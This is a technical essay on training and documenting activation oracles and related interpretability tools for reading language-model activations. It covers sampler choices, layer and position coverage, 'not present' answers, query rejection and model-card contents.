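| Target model | Layers supplied together | Multi-layer accuracy | Single-layer accuracy |
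|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 71.6–72.2% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 6 | 73.7–76.4% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 75.6–77.5% | 69.8% |

The ranges come from a second change to the sampler. For each classification text and question, it drew token positions once, three times or six times, depending on the version. Accuracy rose with more draws, but by at most 2.7 points, while even the weakest multi-layer oracle beat its single-layer counterpart by 5.8 points. More draws also meant more training examples, so varied positions may explain only part of the gain. The tests used only one token position, at the end of each text, so they couldn't show whether the extra draws helped at other positions.

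Always supplying all the layers together also creates a regularity that the oracles may depend on. They never trained on a single layer, and the researcher reported no single-layer queries, so it is unclear whether they can answer them. Leaving out random layers during training, and stating in the prompt which ones are missing, might prevent this dependency. Multi-layer input is also longer, since six layers need six times as many placeholders as one. Bauer and colleagues drew conflicting conclusions about their own multi-layer oracles, so the benefit may not carry over to other tasks.

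### Adding tasks and texts

Karvonen and colleagues provide the main evidence that training on a wider range of tasks helps. They compared an untrained model with three oracles. The first was trained only on the LatentQA questions, the second also on yes/no classification, and the third on the full mixture, which adds text prediction. The full mixture scored highest in 10 of the 12 comparisons mentioned earlier and was within error of the best in the other two. It also made the results less sensitive to the learning rate. With LatentQA alone, accuracy on the hidden-gender test fell from 91% at the best learning rate to 65% at the second best, while accuracy with the full mixture varied much less.

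Each step in this comparison added examples as well as tasks. In the earlier comparison of two Qwen3-8B oracles trained on 400,000 examples each, the one whose training included text prediction did better on most measures, so the gain did not come from quantity alone. An oracle trained on the full million examples did better still, which suggests that quantity also helps.

This only partly separates the effect of variety from that of quantity, and it doesn't show which kind of variety mattered. Text prediction uses different texts from the classification task and reads from anywhere in them, not only near the end. Adding it therefore increased the variety of tasks, texts and positions all at once, and any of these could have produced the gain.

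Sparse autoencoders also benefit from new data. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) fixes the training budget at 128 million activations and varies how many of them are distinct. For an autoencoder with about 64,000 features, explained variance was 0.586 when training repeated one million activations 128 times, and 0.665 when all 128 million were distinct. Repeating a small sample is therefore a poor substitute for collecting a larger one, though the comparison doesn't cover larger samples that include new kinds of text.

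A team can also make the training texts more like the texts that users will supply. Auditors usually read activations from the target model's own output, while half of the original text-prediction data is web pages. Bauer and colleagues switched text prediction to the target model's own reasoning, but they call the resulting gain of 0.03 on AObench modest. Their reasoning texts were disproportionately about maths, so the swap may have replaced one narrow source with another. The new data also takes more compute to produce, because the target model has to write it.

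Other changes made no measurable difference or had mixed results. Choosing scattered positions instead of neighbouring ones did not significantly change Bauer and colleagues' scores, and training on narrow tasks only brought their oracles level with linear probes. Training in two stages, the first mostly on text prediction and the second mostly on questions, also brought no meaningful improvement. In another experiment, they used reinforcement learning to reward oracles for, among other things, changing their answers when the activations changed, but some scores rose and others fell. Karvonen and colleagues spent about $1,000 on descriptions of sparse autoencoder features as extra training data, but the results were too mixed to justify the added complexity.

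The changes may still prevent dependencies despite these results. Removing a dependency improves only the queries that used to fail because of it, and an average score may include few of them. For example, Bauer and colleagues' AObench results use at least 20 token positions by default, so they would reveal little about whether a change fixed queries with a single activation. A team should judge a new sampler mainly on queries that don't follow the old sampler's pattern.

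Short training runs can help with this, since Bauer and colleagues saw most of the improvement on their evaluations within the first 10% of training. But a fix that relies on rare examples may take longer to have a visible effect.

Varying the tasks, positions and layers also does not reduce a dependency on the model that supplies the activations. Bersia and Gaintseva followed the original recipe, including its mixture of tasks and layers, and their oracles still developed blind spots for the words their source models were hiding. Training on activations from many models might help, but they did not test this.

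### Teaching the tool to say "not present"

Jakkli and colleagues recommend training oracles to admit uncertainty, which the original recipe doesn't do. One way is to include examples with the answer "not present", which needn't be very common. Suppose again that the activations don't reveal which of three equally common tones an assistant is using. If the sampler labels a share q of these examples "not present" and the rest with the true tone, the best oracle gives "not present" a probability of q and each tone (1 − q)/3. "Not present" becomes the most likely answer once q exceeds a quarter. For a yes/no question with equally common answers, the threshold is a third.

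"Not present" could mean that the target model isn't flattering the user, or that the activations don't show whether it is. An answer such as "These activations do not show this" avoids the confusion.

Evidence from ordinary language models supports this approach. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) trains models to decline questions when their own token probabilities suggest uncertainty. This reduced hallucination, but extra practice on the same hard questions without the option to decline did not. On all six models tested, the method did about as well as one that used correctness labels. It can't catch answers that are wrong but confident, though, and a tool with a hidden dependency may well give such answers. Labels based on the positions supplied, as in the revised sampler, don't have this weakness.

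Labels taken from the text show only what the text has revealed so far. They can't show whether the target model has noticed it, or whether the activations contain something that never appears in the text, such as a secret word. A sampler that used these labels for secret words would train the oracle to answer "not present" in exactly the cases auditors care about. Training examples for those cases must come from target models whose secrets the team already knows.

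### Changing the design of the tool

Some designs require fewer sampling choices. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* adds an "observer" role to the target model and trains it to answer questions about the assistant's behaviour. The observer can use everything the model computed while reading the conversation, so nobody has to select token positions or layers. Its average AUC on five tests was 0.907, compared with 0.796 for an activation oracle. The two were also trained on different questions, so the gap doesn't measure the benefit of removing that selection.

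The observer still depends on the questions it was trained on. Adding it changes the target model, which then needs further training to keep the assistant's behaviour the same. The observer is also unsuitable for finding out what a particular activation contains.

In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, Feng (2026) trains a tool that still takes an activation direction as input but outputs a text that should strongly activate that direction. Training rewards similarity between the direction and the activations that the text produces in the target model, so it needs no labels and can use directions from many sources. The user can detect failures on unfamiliar directions by running the text through the target model and checking whether it activates the direction. However, the user still has to work out what the text has in common with the direction.

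### When to reject a query

No sampler can restore information that the user has left out. In the earlier example where the baseline only cancels an offset, even a refitted decoder was barely better than guessing. Dropout would stop that decoder from giving wildly wrong answers, but it would not make it useful. An interface that rejects the query and prompts the user for the baseline is simpler and takes less work, and the user can usually supply the baseline by running the target model on the full text.

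Rejecting a query also makes sense when retraining costs too much, or when the tool has failed on similar queries. Code can easily check the layer, the number of activations, the length of the text, the version of the target model and whether the baseline is present. It is much harder to check whether a question is too unlike those in training.

An interface that rejected every query outside the support of the training data would be too strict. It would have blocked Karvonen and colleagues' secret-word tests, which use fine-tuned models, and queries from middle layers not used in training, where classification worked well. A better interface would accept both kinds of query and reject those from the earliest layers.

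A warning may be enough for untested queries if a researcher will read it. An automated monitor that acts on the tool's answers is likely to ignore warnings, so for these queries it should receive an error instead of an answer.

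## What should a tool's documentation state?

An interface can reject unsupported queries only if someone has written down which queries the tool supports. For activation oracles, the published descriptions of the training data are inconsistent on this point in several places. The inconsistencies look like ordinary mistakes, which are hard to avoid when a training method keeps changing and several groups write about it, but they could still mislead a user.

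### Conflicting descriptions of one recipe

In the original paper, Karvonen and colleagues describe the text-prediction task in two ways. In the main text, each example supplies between 1 and 20 neighbouring activations, with every number equally likely. In the appendix, half of the examples supply a single activation and the other half supply between 1 and 50. The table shows what each version would mean for the task's 600,000 examples.

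| Activations supplied | Main text | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 306,000 |
| 2 to 20 | 570,000 | 114,000 |
| More than 20 | 0 | 180,000 |

A user who has read only the main text might avoid supplying 30 activations, although the oracle may have been trained on many such queries. The discrepancy in the share of single activations matters more. If the main text is right, the oracle was trained on about a tenth as many single-activation queries for this task as the appendix suggests. The appendix is probably the better guide because it is more detailed. The code is public, but a user who has seen only one of the two descriptions has no reason to check it.

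Both parts of the paper describe the text for this task as half web pages and half chatbot conversations. But Bauer and colleagues write that the original paper "only used pre-training data", meaning web pages. A user who believes this could blame a lack of chat data when the oracle does badly on a chat transcript.

It also affects how to read their comparisons, because the baseline they call the original recipe predicts text from web pages alone. On Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models, ceselder's *Ablation 2b* describes one of the oracles from these comparisons as reading layer 22 instead of layer 18, with everything else at the original defaults. But the original recipe uses three layers. The baseline that scored 0.244 on AObench therefore seems to be similar to the released oracle but not identical. The gain of 0.03 from switching to the target model's own reasoning might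 have been different if the baseline had included chat data.

In the forum post that first presented *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli and colleagues list the training data as 60,000 question-answer pairs, 300,000 system-prompt tasks and 600,000 text-prediction tasks. The original appendix has 64,000 examples about system prompts and 336,000 yes/no classification examples, so they seem to have attached the larger number to the wrong task. Someone relying on the post would overestimate the oracle's training on hidden instructions almost fivefold. They also wouldn't learn that about a third of the training examples are yes/no questions, and might blame an unfamiliar format when the oracle fails on one.

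The same post places the middle of Qwen3-8B at layer 16 of 32, but the model has 36 layers and the oracle was trained on layer 18. A user who copied the number would be reading a layer the oracle wasn't trained on. This would probably do little harm, because oracles handle other middle layers well.

Bauer and colleagues wrote in a forum post that their sampler supplies one, two or three activations with a probability of 20% each, and a random subset of positions with a probability of 50%. These add up to 110%. Single activations make up 20% of the examples if the last figure should be 40%, or 18% if the code treats the figures as relative weights. This difference hardly matters, and the later paper leaves the probabilities out. But neither the post nor the paper gives the size of the random subset, so a user can't tell whether queries with ten scattered activations were common or rare in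 training.

Bauer and colleagues also give the wrong token count for the first 10% of training, which brought most of their improvement. They put it at about 200,000 tokens, but their main runs used 50 million, so 10% is 5 million. A team that planned its test of a fix around the smaller figure might stop 25 times too early and conclude that the fix had failed.

### What released tools document

Researchers already have two standard formats for this information. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) introduced the datasheet, which accompanies a dataset and covers, among other things, how its creators collected and sampled the data. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) introduced a similar document for trained models, which covers a model's intended uses and its performance under different conditions. An interpretability tool needs some of both, because the sampler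 belongs in a datasheet but the people it affects will mostly read the model card.

The table compares the cards of five released tools. The first two, kitft's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* and one by ceselder, are verbalizers from natural language autoencoders. The next two are the layer-22 oracle and *Oracle Lens (AO)*, which lists the concepts in an activation of Qwen3.6-27B. The last is *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)*, which uses a mapping fitted on a set of texts to relate activations in earlier layers to the model's final layer. A dash means the card leaves out the information, although a linked file or paper might include it.

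| Tool | Layers | Token positions | Text length | First tokens | Source text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kitft's verbalizer | 20 | – | – | – | Half WildChat, half Ultra-FineWeb |
| ceselder's verbalizer | 24 | – | – | – | FineFineWeb, in the name of a linked dataset |
| Layer-22 oracle | 22 | – | – | – | FineWeb and LatentQA, in the name of the recipe |
| Oracle Lens | Every fourth layer from 20 to 60 | – | – | – | – |
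| Jacobian lens | 9, 18 and 21 to 27 | After the first 16 | Up to 128 tokens | Skips the first 16 | FineWeb |

All five cards give the layers, but only the last gives the positions, the text length or the treatment of the first tokens. It does so in two lines of a settings table, which are enough for a user to work out that activations from token 5 and token 500 are both outside the range used to fit the lens.

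The other cards focus on how to insert an activation into the tool. ceselder warns users to apply the formula from training instead of the usual one for autoencoders. The table of settings in *nla-qwen3-4b-universal-av* has the heading "the part everyone gets wrong". In the sample code for another verbalizer, *nla-phi4-universal-av-v2*, anicka notes that the prompt must match the one used in training. These warnings are useful because the settings vary so much. For example, Oracle Lens rescales every activation to a length of 16,000, while anicka's code rescales them to 150. Authors may also document insertion more carefully because they have seen users get it wrong, while a badly chosen position is easier to miss.

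Even a precise card can leave a fixed part of the prompt unexplained. The prompt for Oracle Lens describes the activation as coming from layer 20, and the sample code keeps this wording for all 11 supported layers. The prompt for *nla-qwen3-4b-universal-av*, by contrast, includes the depth that the activation came from. Someone used to that tool might "correct" the layer number in the Oracle Lens prompt. If the number never changed in training, the corrected prompt would be unlike any that Oracle Lens was trained on. A sentence on the card telling users to leave the number alone would prevent this.

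Sample code can also mislead users. The code on the layer-22 oracle's card loads the baseline oracle, with a comment instructing the user to change the name. The page for ceselder's verbalizer includes generic instructions for running a language model, which use the prompt "Who are you?" and supply no activation.

### A statement of supported queries

A one-page statement could collect the missing information. For each field, it would give the value used in training, whether the sampler fixed or varied it, whether anyone has tested queries outside that value, and the results of any such tests. Here is such a statement for the released Qwen3-8B oracle, based on the original paper.

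| Field | Value in training | Fixed or varied | Tested outside it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | Original Qwen3-8B | Fixed | Yes, on fine-tuned copies | About 14% on PersonaQA, against 5% without oracle training |
| Type of input | Activations | Fixed | Yes, on differences between two models' activations | About 2 out of 5, level with a specialised method |
| Layer | 9, 18 or 27, one per example | Varied | Yes | Good at 33% and 66% depth, poor at 0% and 10% |
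| Number of activations | 1 to 50 (main text: 1 to 20), or every token of a passage | Varied | Not reported | Not reported |
| Spacing | Neighbouring tokens | Fixed | Not reported | Not reported |
| Last position, for yes/no questions | 1 to 5 tokens before the end | Varied | Not reported | Not reported |
| First token of the text | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Length of the source text | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
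| Source text | Web pages, chatbot conversations, seven classification datasets, LatentQA | Varied | Yes, on seven new datasets | Better than the untrained model, which was near chance |
| Questions | Yes/no, open-ended, text prediction | Varied | Yes, including questions about secret words | Much better than without oracle training |
| Option to decline | None | Fixed | Not reported | Often answers despite low confidence |
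| Insertion | Added after the second layer, at matched length | Fixed | Not reported | Not reported |

The statement needs separate columns for what the sampler fixed and what happened outside those settings. The rows for the target model and the layer show that neither column can be predicted from the other. Some results in the table, including those for layers, are for the paper's oracles as a group, so a statement written by the authors should give separate figures for Qwen3-8B.

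Users can see from the cells marked "not reported" what to test first. For example, someone who wants to read activations from the middle of a long transcript would find that the paper gives no limit on text length and no results for yes/no questions about the middle of a text. They can then run a small test on transcripts with known answers before relying on the oracle.

The statement should also distinguish what a tool's developers want it to do from what it was trained to do. Karvonen and colleagues want their oracles to accept sparse autoencoder features as well as activations, but the released oracle's training data contained no such features. A user could easily mistake this aim for a description of what the oracle learned to read.

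Users will apply a tool outside its stated range whatever the documentation contains. In *Exploring generalization in NLAs*, for instance, a user runs a layer-20 verbalizer on all 28 layers of the target model because training one for every layer would be expensive. Adding results like these to the documentation would save later users from repeating the work.

Documentation should also specify the exact version of the tool that each statement covers. EvilScript labels an older oracle for Gemma 4 as "legacy" because the training conventions have changed. The card recommends it only for uses such as reproducing earlier results and comparing the old and new conventions. Without that label, a user could easily apply the newer oracle's instructions to the older one.

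### What software can check

The type of input a tool accepts determines how much of its documentation the software can enforce. If a user supplies saved activations, which are lists of numbers, the code can count the lists and confirm that each has the 4,096 numbers expected for Qwen3-8B. But it can't determine which layer or position they came from, how long the text was, or whether the target model was a fine-tuned copy.

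The code can check all of these if the interface accepts a text and a list of positions and runs the target model itself. The list also shows whether the positions are neighbours and whether they include the first token. Users who have to work with saved activations can store the same details with each one, but the code can't verify that those details are correct.

Some projects already have a settings file where these limits could go. The one for ceselder's verbalizer is small and contains the marker token, the scaling and the activation length, and ceselder tells users never to type these values in by hand. Oracle Lens has a similar file, which is the final authority on the prompt and the insertion method, according to its card. If these files also listed the permitted layers, numbers of activations and text lengths, the loading code could check each query against them.

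For this field, it is more useful to show the user a few training questions and the results on unfamiliar ones than to compare each new question with the training templates. That comparison would flag nearly everything a user might want to ask.

### Conditions that nobody has noticed

Authors can't list a condition they haven't noticed, and those are the conditions most likely to cause trouble. No template can solve this, but authors can publish the sampler's code, its random seed and a sample of finished examples so that other people can find conditions the authors missed.

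Users need the exact version of the code that produced the tool, because it shows how the sampler makes each choice. For the original recipe, the code would show whether windows contain up to 20 activations or up to 50. *Activation Oracle for google/gemma-2-2b-it* is a good example because it includes the full training settings and identifies the revision of the code. The settings alone aren't enough, because the card gives the "activation policy" as "explicit", which means little without the code.

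The seed is the number that starts the random number generator. With the same seed, code, data and software versions, another researcher should get the same examples. agu18dec's *oracle-lens-data* provides stored conversations and a seeded program that regenerates the activations used in training, bit for bit.

The description of that dataset also includes two conditions missing from the Oracle Lens card, which comes from the same account. The activations come only from text that the model generated, and a filter removes outputs that are empty or that immediately repeat a run of 20 tokens. If Oracle Lens trained on this data, it saw no activations from users' messages or from a model stuck in that kind of loop. However, the card mentions successful readings from the start of the assistant's turn, before the model had generated anything, so the tool may not strictly require model-generated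 text.

A random seed helps only if it controls every random choice. *Trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles* reports that some yes/no results on PersonaQA could not be directly compared with the original paper's baseline of 69%. It attributes this to a suspected bug in the original code that makes the questions with the answer "No" change from run to run.

Finished examples are useful even to people who never run the code. A sample of 10,000, each with its text, layer, positions, question and answer, is enough for the tabulation described earlier and would probably take up tens of megabytes. The activations need much more space, because each one occupies about 8 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. By the appendix's figures, a text-prediction example supplies 13 activations on average, so 10,000 examples would need about 1.1 gigabytes and all 600,000 about 65 gigabytes. Publishing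 the text and positions takes less space, and anyone with the target model can then recompute the activations.

Authors can't always publish the training text, especially if it contains private conversations. They can still release the positions, the layers and the length of each text, which are enough to find many regularities. With a proprietary model such as Claude Haiku 3.5, outsiders can't compute the activations either. Its developers could publish a table of how often each position, number of activations and type of question occurred in training, so that readers could see any value that never varied.
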